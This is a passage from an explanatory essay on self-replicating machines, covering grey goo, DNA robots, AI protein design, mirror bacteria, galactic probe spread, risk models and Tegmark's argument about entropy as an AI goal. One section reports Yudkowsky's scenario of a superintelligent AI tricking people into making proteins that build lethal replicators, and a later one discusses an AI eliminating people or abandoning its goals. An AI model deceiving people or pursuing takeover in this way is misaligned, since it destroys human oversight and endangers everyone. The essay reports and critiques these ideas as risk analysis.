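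Drexler expressed regret over the term "grey goo" in the same months. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) he wrote that talk of runaway machines had spurred fears, held back rational debate and drawn attention away from subjects such as competition between countries. Smalley blamed him for those fears. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the writers thought self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler regretted the effect of the phrase but did not withdraw the claim that such machines are physically possible.

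### What laboratories can make

Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. The most demanding use today is in quantum computing. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit processor built around nine phosphorus atoms, positioned in silicon using a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope is enormous compared with its product, and the method suits a few elements on one kind of surface. The processor also has far fewer positioned atoms than the million in Drexler's assembler.

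Researchers have come closer to building moving machines with DNA. Strands of DNA pair up in predictable ways, so researchers can design strands that fold themselves into hinges, boxes and switches. In 2024 a team at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm described a DNA device that hides a pattern of cell-killing molecules and exposes it only in acidic surroundings, such as those inside tumours. It slowed tumour growth in mice by up to 70%. Such devices cannot build anything, although newspapers call them nanorobots.

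In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues at New York University described DNA robots about 100 nanometres across that assemble copies of themselves. The researchers supplied prefabricated pieces and drove the process by changing the temperature and ultraviolet light. This is the harmless kind of self-replication that Phoenix and Drexler had in mind, and it stops when the researchers stop. Neither DNA research nor work on positioning atoms has produced a general-purpose assembler, or a machine that could supply itself outside a laboratory.

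### Could an AI design them?

Grey goo had largely dropped out of scientific discussion by the 2010s, but self-replicating nanomachines returned in arguments about AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky described how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. It designs proteins and gets people to make them without knowing what they are for. The proteins build better machinery, which in turn builds diamond-like "bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and attack everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this as a minimum, because he expected a mind much cleverer than his to think of something better. In this scenario the AI builds the replicators deliberately as a weapon, rather than someone releasing them by accident, so the reassurance that nobody has a motive to build them no longer applies.

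Self-replicating nanomachines are worth taking seriously partly because molecular machines already copy themselves in living things. A designer is not limited to evolution's small steps and does not have to understand all of chemistry. Engineers cannot predict how every possible bridge would behave, so they choose designs whose behaviour they can calculate and add a margin for error. An AI could similarly restrict itself to reactions it can predict, and it would need only one design that works.

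AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, is a good precedent for replacing laboratory work with computation. In 2020 it predicted most proteins' shapes from their sequences about as accurately as experiments could measure them, after biologists had worked on the problem for about 50 years. Critics can also cite it, because it learned from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and no comparable collection exists for the reactions an assembler would need.

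Critics also doubt that calculation can take the place of experiments in this kind of chemistry. The rate of a reaction depends on the energy barrier E that the molecules must get over:

$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/RT}$$

where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. At room temperature, a mistake of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in E changes the predicted rate tenfold. That is less than 2% of the energy of a typical bond between two carbon atoms, and the approximate methods that chemists use for large molecules often miss by more. Exact methods exist, but their cost rises so steeply with the number of electrons that they work only for small molecules. A designer would therefore have to test reactions in a laboratory. A cleverer designer needs fewer tests, but each one still takes hours or weeks, and a machine that has to build the next machine cannot be tested before it exists.

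*grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post about machines like Yudkowsky's, repeats Smalley's argument that precise chemistry needs something very like an enzyme. If so, the best possible nanomachines might look a lot like bacteria, which evolution has had billions of years to improve. The post also quotes a defender of Drexler, who says Smalley invented an unworkable design and then refuted it. That criticism is fair to Smalley's article about fingers, but it doesn't address his argument about enzymes, which he made two years later, after Drexler had explained what he was really proposing.

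Some recent evidence bears on the first step of Yudkowsky's story, protein engineering, which Drexler also listed among the routes to molecular manufacturing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose language models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated the shapes of the new proteins. A specialised biology model then proposed amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

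According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 candidates tested bound to their targets (10.9%). Eighteen of the 35 bound to a single target, and only one bound to another. The models did better when they had less to invent, as in redesigning the binding loops of known antibodies, where 128 of 182 versions bound. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect some of the results reproduce training data. Against this, OpenAI found signs of binding in two very different sequences for the same new shape, which differed at 44 positions.

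How much this result supports the idea of AI-designed nanomachines depends on whether their parts can be tested separately. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each design for a part has the same 10.9% chance of working. If all ten had to work together at the first attempt, the chance of success would be about one in four billion. If each part could be tested separately, the designer would need about 92 tests on average. The experiment therefore supports the view that an AI can find working molecules quickly, but needs laboratory tests to identify them. A protein that sticks to another protein is also far simpler than a machine that builds things. It works in water, through ordinary biochemistry, and Smalley never denied that precise construction was possible under those conditions. OpenAI's experiment did not test the dry, diamond-building chemistry that he and Drexler disagreed about.

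### Mirror bacteria

The closest thing to grey goo that biologists think someone might actually make is a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the amino acids in living things are almost all left-handed and the sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. No such bacterium exists, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror-image DNA. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

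Smalley's objections do not apply to mirror bacteria. Reversed molecules interact with one another just as the originals do, so a complete mirror cell should work by ordinary biochemistry, in water. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who once worked towards mirror cells and now opposes making them, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that making one does not depend on a breakthrough that might never come.

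They also resemble grey goo in having few natural enemies. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that limit bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, and a reversed shape may escape them. Most antibiotics would fail for the same reason. The long history of life offers no reassurance, because evolution could not have produced such a cell. A cell with one reversed part would not function, and no series of small steps leads to a cell with all of them reversed. Mirror life could only come from people who set out to make it, like grey goo in Phoenix and Drexler's account.

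Grey goo turns whatever it touches into copies of itself, but much of the food around a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes this as a handicap, but reports that a sturdy enough strain might still thrive. Mirror bacteria could evolve, and they would do their damage by infecting plants and animals and displacing other microbes, but they would leave most of the living matter on Earth uneaten.

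Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Several of them had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their research.

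Other scientists are less sure of the danger or the timetable. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supported a cautious approach but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Participants at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 disagreed about how immune systems would respond to mirror cells and whether the cells could survive outdoors, according to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One speaker said that important evidence for judging the threat was missing, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

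Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. The British government's chief scientific adviser held an expert meeting, and the UK Government published its notes as *Mirror life* (2025). According to *Mirror-image life*, an encyclopaedia article, the meeting recommended preventing the development of replicating mirror organisms, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and several charitable funders said they would not fund such work. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Scientific Advisory Board asked governments to agree on "red lines" well before the technology is ready, because the risk rises sharply once replication becomes possible.

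Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, explain that waiting would be dangerous because governments usually regulate a technology as they learn from its early failures. With mirror life, containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and there may be few warning signs beforehand. The WHO thinks that medicines for people would be extremely difficult to develop and distribute in time, and that protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to renounce mirror life unconditionally, even if it suspects other countries of pursuing it, and to work openly with China on shared restraint.

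Scientists have not agreed on how early to stop. Some would ban making a mirror ribosome because, they argue, it could lead to a cell that reproduces. Participants at the National Academies' workshop also suggested that serious technical hurdles might remain even after that step, and many wanted any limit to allow for mirror-image medicines.

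## How far runaway replicators could spread through a galaxy

Drexler's arithmetic implies that replicators doubling every 1,000 seconds would outweigh the Sun in 44 hours. Matching the mass of the Milky Way's stars, about 60 billion times the Sun's, would take only 36 more doublings, or ten hours. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and nothing travels faster, so replicators would need at least that long to spread from one side to the other, nearly a hundred million times the ten hours calculated from doubling alone.

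### Where the doubling stops

Suppose that replicators had somehow turned the whole Sun into copies of themselves. They would need another star's worth of matter to double again, and the nearest Sun-like stars, in the Alpha Centauri system, are 4.4 light-years away. A doubling that would otherwise take 17 minutes would take more than four years if they travelled at the speed of light, and 44 years at a tenth of that speed.

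After that the population could grow only as fast as its frontier advanced, like the infestation that Freitas imagined spreading round the Earth on the wind. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a thin disc. A wave that has spread through the disc at speed v for a time t has reached a mass of roughly

$$M \approx \pi v^2 t^2\,\Sigma$$

where Σ is the mass of stars per unit area of the disc. Under this rule each doubling takes 41% of all the time that has passed so far. A wave 10,000 years old needs another 4,100 years to double, and one 50,000 years old needs another 20,000.

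Energy is a tighter limit than travel for anything that wants to consume stars. To turn a planet or star into machines, replicators must lift its matter out of its own gravity. For a ball of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, the energy needed is

$$U = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

where G is the gravitational constant. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and replicators could in principle capture all of it by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Dividing the energy by this power gives the shortest time in which sunlight could do the job:

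| Body | Energy to pull it apart | Time at the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 79 minutes |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ J | 170 years |
| Sun | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ J | 19 million years |

Real planets and stars are denser in the middle, which makes them harder to pull apart. The correction is small for the Earth, but it raises the Sun's figure to roughly 50 million years, or about half that if the heat already in its gas supplied some of the energy. About three-quarters of the galaxy's stars are red dwarfs, which are small and so dim that pulling most of them apart would take about a billion years of their own light. Machines that could fuse a star's hydrogen themselves might work much faster, since the fuel holds about a thousand times the energy needed, but they would be very different from the bacterium-sized foragers of the grey goo scenario.

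The last limit is the supply of building material. Stars are about 98% hydrogen and helium, which are useless for building. A hydrogen atom normally forms only one bond, so it can end a chain of atoms but not extend it, and helium forms almost no bonds. The four rocky planets of the solar system together have about six millionths of the Sun's mass. If other systems are similar, replicators made of rock and metal could consume every rocky planet in the galaxy and leave more than 99.99% of its ordinary matter untouched. The Sun contains several thousand Earth masses of heavier elements, but they are mixed through its gas.

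*On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (2019) proposes getting around the shortage with tiny machines that collect hydrogen as they cross a dense interstellar cloud. In its example, 100 machines multiply until their total mass is about 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly that of a comet several kilometres across. This is a negligible fraction of a galaxy's mass, and the proposal still needs a way to make solid parts out of hydrogen.

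### Reaching every star

Replicators could capture a star's energy without consuming the star, by turning a planet into solar collectors. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might send self-copying probes to other galaxies, using only technology that known physics seems to allow. The plan begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Automated machines use a tenth of the captured energy to launch rock and metal into space, and turn half of the planet's material into more collectors, a process that takes five years. The added power speeds up the work. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four.

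The result is a swarm of thin mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. A wave of replicators could therefore take nearly all of a star's light while using less than 0.1% of its planets' mass.

The swarm's energy then launches the probes. Each carries a 30-gram replicator, and most of the rest of its weight is fuel for slowing down. A fusion-powered probe would weigh 15 tonnes at launch and travel at 80% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how many galaxies such probes could ever reach, given that the expansion of the universe is carrying the distant ones away:

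| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.1 billion |

Sending two fusion probes to each of the 762 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output, including losses in collecting the energy and launching the probes. If the smallest workable replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, it would take 11,400 years of that output, still a short time on a cosmic scale. The paper's weakest assumption is how common large dust grains are. A grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe moving at 99% of light speed, and if large grains were ten times as common as the paper assumes, leaving our small group of galaxies would become difficult.

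Spreading through one galaxy is easier than spreading between galaxies, because the distances are shorter and the probes can travel more slowly. In older schemes, each probe hops to a nearby star, builds copies and sends them on. If each hop covers five light-years at a tenth of light speed, and building the next probe takes 500 years (the copying time in a design Freitas published in 1980), crossing the galaxy takes 20,000 hops and 11 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead launch probes from a few bases to almost every star at once, so that two or three generations of probes would be enough. At half the speed of light, crossing the galaxy takes 200,000 years.

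### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in the galaxy, some would have reached Earth by now. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing colonists with von Neumann probes, which do not need food or company. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Tipler estimated that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could fill the galaxy in about 200 million years, a small fraction of its age. He concluded that no other civilisations exist because no probes are here.

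Even a cautious estimate makes the absence of alien probes in the solar system hard to explain. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) multiplied the number of societies that have ever arisen around other stars by the share that launch probes, the number of missions each launches and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest guesses gave 100 alien probes in the solar system, and his highest gave 100 billion.

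The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that if probes really multiplied exponentially, a single one would convert the whole mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years. They argued that any civilisation clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger and refrain. Letters answering Tipler in *Physics Today* in 1982 had already raised the objection that the probes would be ravenous and that space radiation might change their programs, according to a digest by Science Frontiers.

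Sagan and Newman's number cannot be a forecast. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives their result as 150 generations and about 10⁴⁷ probes, which would then start consuming one another. The mass of all the galaxy's stars, divided among that many probes, is about a milligram each. Probes could travel throughout the galaxy in two million years, but taking apart even one star like the Sun, using the energy of its own light, would take tens of millions. A weaker form of their argument survives, because a wave of probes that took only the planets and the starlight would need far less time and be nearly as bad for anyone living in the galaxy.

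### Mutation

Sagan and Newman disagreed with Tipler about whether probes would stay under control. They expected copying errors to eventually produce a probe that ignored its limits and multiplied like a cancer. Tipler had accepted in his original paper that mutation was a danger, but thought engineers could prevent it by making any faulty copy fail to start. Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the probe's instructions that changes if they do. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error goes unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷. That should catch damaged instructions, but it wouldn't protect against a mistake in the original design, which every copy would inherit, or against somebody who writes new instructions and a matching checksum.

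Wiley also compares probes with living cells. Putting one probe at every star takes about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that, even without better engineering, the risk for a galaxy should be about 100,000 times smaller than for a person. Roughly two people in five develop cancer, so this would put the risk at four in a million for each mission. The comparison assumes that copying a whole spacecraft is as reliable as dividing a cell, for which there is no evidence. It also leaves out what happens after every star has a probe, and the machines might sit there for billions of years.

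Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only two or three generations, which leaves little chance for small changes to build up and for natural selection to favour the lines that copy fastest, as could happen over 20,000 hops. The risk of a single disastrous error remains, since both plans need about the same number of copies in total.

The astronomers Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow their spread. Wiley replies that the predators would have to catch the original probes, which move outwards at top speed in all directions, and that a mutant appearing behind the frontier has to stop and copy itself just as they do. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) makes the same point, but notes that probes waiting at a star would be easier prey. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues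 that accidents and other hazards could make it as hard for probes to spread widely as for a living species. But the number of probes would still grow as long as they were copied faster than they were lost.

Wiley describes three ways such a cancer could start: a reckless civilisation launches crude probes, an advanced one launches sophisticated probes that go wrong, or a malevolent one starts it deliberately. He sets aside the malevolent case because neither Tipler nor Sagan had it in mind, but it is the hardest to rule out because none of the engineering safeguards apply to it.

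### Looking for consumed galaxies

Astronomers might be able to tell if replicators have already overrun other galaxies. A swarm that absorbs starlight must radiate the same amount of energy as heat. At around room temperature, it would glow most strongly at infrared wavelengths near ten micrometres, so the galaxy would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared. Astronomers search for this heat as a sign of large civilisations, but a swarm would emit it whether or not anyone controlled the machines.

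Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used the WISE space telescope to survey about 100,000 galaxies. None could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in infrared that they might be converting more than 50%, but dust also absorbs starlight and glows in infrared, and galaxies forming many stars are full of dust. Arp 220, one of the fifty, is a well-known example of such a galaxy.

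Later searches were designed to distinguish heat given off by machines from heat given off by dust. In *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, Chen and Garrett (2021) used the fact that most galaxies that are brighter in infrared are also brighter in radio. They found 21 objects about ten times brighter in infrared than their radio output would predict, and kept two little-known ones as candidates.

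The most careful search so far is by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They took 129 nearby galaxies with brightness measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, and modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one. They then tested whether adding a swarm to the model improved the fit. To check the method, they added artificial swarms to the data 1,419 times at different strengths, including zero. They could detect a swarm that absorbed 4 to 5% of the starlight in a galaxy with little star formation. The models fitted all the real galaxies adequately without a swarm. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms absorbing a quarter of their light.

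In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies for any hidden completely behind a very cold screen and found none.

These results are good evidence that hot, galaxy-wide swarms are rare, but much weaker evidence about replicators that consumed a few planets without collecting starlight, because a planet's mass in compact lumps blocks almost no light. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machine civilisations might spread in a similarly inconspicuous way, without uncontrolled copying.

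How rare would releases have to be for the universe to look as it does? Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models them as an infection. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of starting a wave, which spreads outwards at a fixed speed and makes every galaxy it reaches unfit for observers. The fraction infected by now is

$$f = 1 - e^{-(X_{\text{self}} + X_{\text{wave}})}$$

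where X_self is the expected number of waves that start in a given galaxy and X_wave is the expected number that reach it from others. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a single release per million galaxies over the whole of that time would have infected half the universe. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would do it.

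People can't infer from their own untouched galaxy that almost nobody releases such replicators, because they could not be living in an infected one, however common the waves were. Observations of other galaxies are better evidence, at least for slow waves. Ignoring the expansion of space, a wave that starts a billion light-years away and moves at a tenth of light speed arrives nine billion years after the light from its launch, which leaves plenty of time to see it coming. At 99% of light speed the gap is only ten million years, so no wave might be visible until shortly before one arrived.

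### Would one release be enough?

The novelist Charles Stross described how a single probe might sterilise the galaxy. Cooper sets out the steps in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*. The probe turns the planets of a suitable star into solar-powered computers, which search nearby systems for signs of life. When they find any, they combine the star's whole output into a laser beam with a range of hundreds of light-years, which supposedly destroys an Earth-sized planet in under an hour. By the energy figures above, blowing the Earth apart would take a week of the Sun's output, but boiling its oceans would take only about ten seconds.

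Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, took up Stross's idea in the June 2025 forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. The guesses for superintelligence and replicators come from a longer list of threats. For each threat, the list gives the probability that physics allows it and the probability that, once begun, it would end a galactic civilisation. The last column is the product of the two.

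| Threat | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
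| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Strange matter is a hypothetical dense substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone gave most of the speculative physics a 10% probability simply to reflect uncertainty, and said 1% might be more conservative.

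If the rows were independent, the chance that at least one threat is both real and deadly would be 99.6%. Leaving out the top three lowers it to 74%, and most of that comes from vacuum decay. One commenter pointed out that Stone's 50% came from a survey on whether vacuum decay was possible at all, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that anybody could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics allows. This is too strong. The commenter's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physics can describe but which the observable universe contains far too little matter to make.

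The guesses matter less to Stone's conclusion than the number of chances. If each star system has a probability p of starting a galactic disaster in a given century, then for N systems over T centuries the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{NT}$$

With 100 billion systems and a p of one in a trillion, the risk is about 10% a century, and the cumulative risk passes 99% after 50 centuries. Stone therefore thinks such a disaster is close to inevitable for a civilisation of many independent star systems, and wants to delay interstellar travel until there is a way to govern it. When readers voted on the claim in the title, Stone put its probability at just over 50%.

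### Ord's model of how many planets are safest

Settling other planets is a standard remedy for extinction, because an asteroid or a plague on one leaves the others alive. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, replied to Stone with a simple model that combines this benefit with the new danger. Every century each planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody's. Survivors can resettle the lost planets, so a civilisation ends only if all n planets fail in the same century or if one of them triggers the larger disaster. The total risk per century is

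$$R(n) = 1 - \left(1 - 0.1^{\,n}\right)\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^n$$

For small n, this is very nearly 0.1ⁿ + n × 10⁻⁶. Each new planet divides the first term by ten and adds one in a million to the second.

| Planets | Risk of losing everything, per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 6 | 1 in 143,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 105,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |

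A civilisation is safest on six planets. A seventh adds slightly more danger than it removes, and a civilisation on about 105,000 planets is no safer than one on a single planet.

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily and called the model overly simple. Lowering the galaxy-wide risk from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the optimum only from six planets to twelve. The model also leaves out distance. Resettling a dead planet within a century is plausible between neighbouring stars but impossible across the galaxy, and for the same reason a disaster would take tens of thousands of years to cross it. If the disaster is runaway replicators, that delay gives distant systems time to prepare, provided a warning reaches them first.

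### Are the risks independent?

Both calculations treat each star system as a fresh roll of the dice. Several commenters objected that the systems would have a lot in common, starting with the laws of physics. If vacuum decay is impossible, it is impossible everywhere, and a hundred billion attempts are no more dangerous than one. Let q be the chance that a threat is possible at all. Then the risk over any length of time is

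$$P = q\left[1 - (1-p)^{NT}\right]$$

which can never exceed q. On Stone's own figure, vacuum decay could not contribute more than 50%. A long run without disaster would also be a reason to lower q. Stone answered that a civilisation would still find it very hard to tell an impossible disaster from one that is merely extremely rare.

This objection does little to reduce the risk from replicators, since bacteria already show that self-copying machines are possible. A better reply is that settlements could share rules. AI monitors might travel with every group of settlers and stop anyone who tried to build an unrestrained probe. If the same system governed every star, the risk of a release would no longer grow with the number of stars, but any flaw in the system would exist everywhere. Ord had long thought that settlements should have a common constitution forbidding attacks on one another,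 but noted that even well-meaning settlements could cause accidents. Another reader expected a superintelligent AI to be in control well before anyone reached the stars. Stone thought the first ship might leave before then, but agreed that later, faster ships could probably catch up with it.

In a sequel in February 2026, Stone accepted that this was one of the strongest objections. Stone attributes the danger to a galaxy containing a great many independent actors who are powerful and whose values drift apart. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the risk. A civilisation could, for example, send the same AI to every star, or harvest distant systems with machines and let nobody live there. It could also limit how much matter and energy each group may own, but Stone concedes that this would work only against disasters that take enormous resources to start. Self-replicating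 spacecraft don't take enormous resources, since a 15-tonne probe moving at 80% of light speed carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules, which the Sun gives out in 2.4 microseconds.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Stone thinks that attacking replicators would eventually overcome a star system's defences, because destroying is easier than building and a probe that can study its target's defences can redesign itself to beat them. Stone admits that few people share this view. The argument applies only to replicators with considerable intelligence, because grey goo as originally conceived follows a fixed routine and could not redesign itself.

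Distance helps defenders, because an attacker must concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small area to damage something light-years away. One commenter pointed out that a target can avoid this by moving unpredictably. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive. A space habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of those 200 years could be six million kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived. Planets cannot dodge in this way, so the advantage belongs to a civilisation that has moved off them.

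An invading probe is also very weak when it arrives. It has a few tonnes of equipment and has to build everything else, while the inhabitants of a developed system may control their star's entire energy output. They would still have to find the probe, and a 30-gram replicator on one of millions of asteroids would be hard to spot until it began building on a large scale.

Uninhabited systems have no such defence. If replicators land at a star whose nearest inhabited neighbour is 4.4 light-years away, they could take a planet apart in 31 years on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule. Even if the neighbours send a fleet as soon as light from the landing reaches them, at a tenth of light speed it would arrive 48 years after the landing, when the planet is gone and new probes may have left. At half the speed of light it would arrive after 13 years, with most of the planet still intact. Once a wave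 of probes has left, pursuers cannot overtake it if it travels as fast as they do, which is the same difficulty Chyba and Hand's predators have.

One release could therefore take over every undefended star in the galaxy, so a reliable defence would have to be in place at each star beforehand. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) describes a scenario in which an older civilisation has already done this, with a network of probes that guards the galaxy against runaway replicators. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation might also send out "police probes" to stop anyone else from claiming the galaxy first. They regard humanity's survival as some evidence against the existence of probes that wipe out young civilisations, because placing such probes everywhere would take so few resources that few civilisations would escape. A police force would consist of billions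 of von Neumann probes with the power to destroy whatever they found, and a design flaw or a hostile takeover could lead them to cause the disaster they were meant to prevent.

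## Entropy as the goal of an AI

Grey goo and runaway probes need only the ability to copy themselves, whereas an entropy maximiser needs a goal that hardly anybody shares. Somebody would have to give it that goal, or its training would have to produce it. Entropy may be a less absurd goal than it sounds, partly because physicists can define it precisely, which they can't do for happiness or justice. There is also a political argument for it, that the universe favours whatever produces entropy fastest.

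### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark was writing about "friendly AI", meaning an AI that goes on protecting people and what they value after it has become far more intelligent than they are. His argument has four steps:

1. As an AI learns more about the world, a goal stated in human terms may turn out to be undefined.
2. A goal stated purely in physical quantities will stay well defined.
3. Entropy is one of these quantities.
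4. Nobody has yet found a goal that is both well defined and desirable.

Tegmark concludes that a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal would probably achieve it better by getting rid of people, who are a historical accident and not the best solution to any problem in physics. He does not recommend entropy as a goal, but a designer who cared about precision above all else could accept the first three steps, ignore the fourth, and choose it.

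### Do human goals become undefined?

Tegmark doubts human goals because words like "good", "meaningful" and "delicious" come from preferences that evolved by helping our ancestors reproduce. These words may not refer to anything an AI could define rigorously. A "goodness" function would have to score every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe. There are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of these arrangements, and most contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody knows how good they are.

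That requires more precision than an agent needs. Someone who wants a warm house can choose a heater without having preferences about most arrangements of atoms. Similarly, an AI would only have to rank the outcomes it could bring about.

A goal can also survive a change in the agent's picture of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied an agent that replaces its model of the world when its goal refers to things in the old one. The proposed remedy is to translate the goal. If φ(s′|s) is the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state s′ of the old one, the value of s becomes

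$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s'\,|\,s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then finds out that there are five. A program searched for the φ under which the two models match most closely on what the agent's moves do and what it would see. The best φ matched each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal assigned 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

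De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models, but it gives a rough test: a goal survives if the new picture of the world contains something that behaves like the thing the goal referred to. Warmth passed this test when physicists stopped believing that heat was a fluid, but the souls in Tegmark's example might not. Human welfare seems more likely to pass, because people will still be hurt and helped whatever physicists discover, although an AI might find several things that "welfare" could have meant.

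Tegmark also worries that an AI might understand its goal perfectly and still drop it. He compares this with contraception, which people use although evolution selected them for spreading their genes. But people never had the goal of spreading their genes. Evolution gave them desires for sex, food and company, and they still pursue those. The example is good evidence that a selection process can produce goals different from what it selects for, but poor evidence that agents abandon their goals. And if an AI could come to find protecting people banal, it could presumably come to find maximising entropy banal too.

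### Do physical goals stay defined?

According to Tegmark, only goals expressed in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. De Blanc had already described a counterexample. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its goal refers to something that may not appear in its new model.

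Physicists did find a way to define temperature in quantum mechanics, so this goal would survive, but it would have to be translated into the new theory, just as a human goal might be. Physical quantities have survived such translation better than most human concepts. But "guaranteed" is too strong, especially since Tegmark himself says that the laws of physics are not fully known.

### Is entropy well defined?

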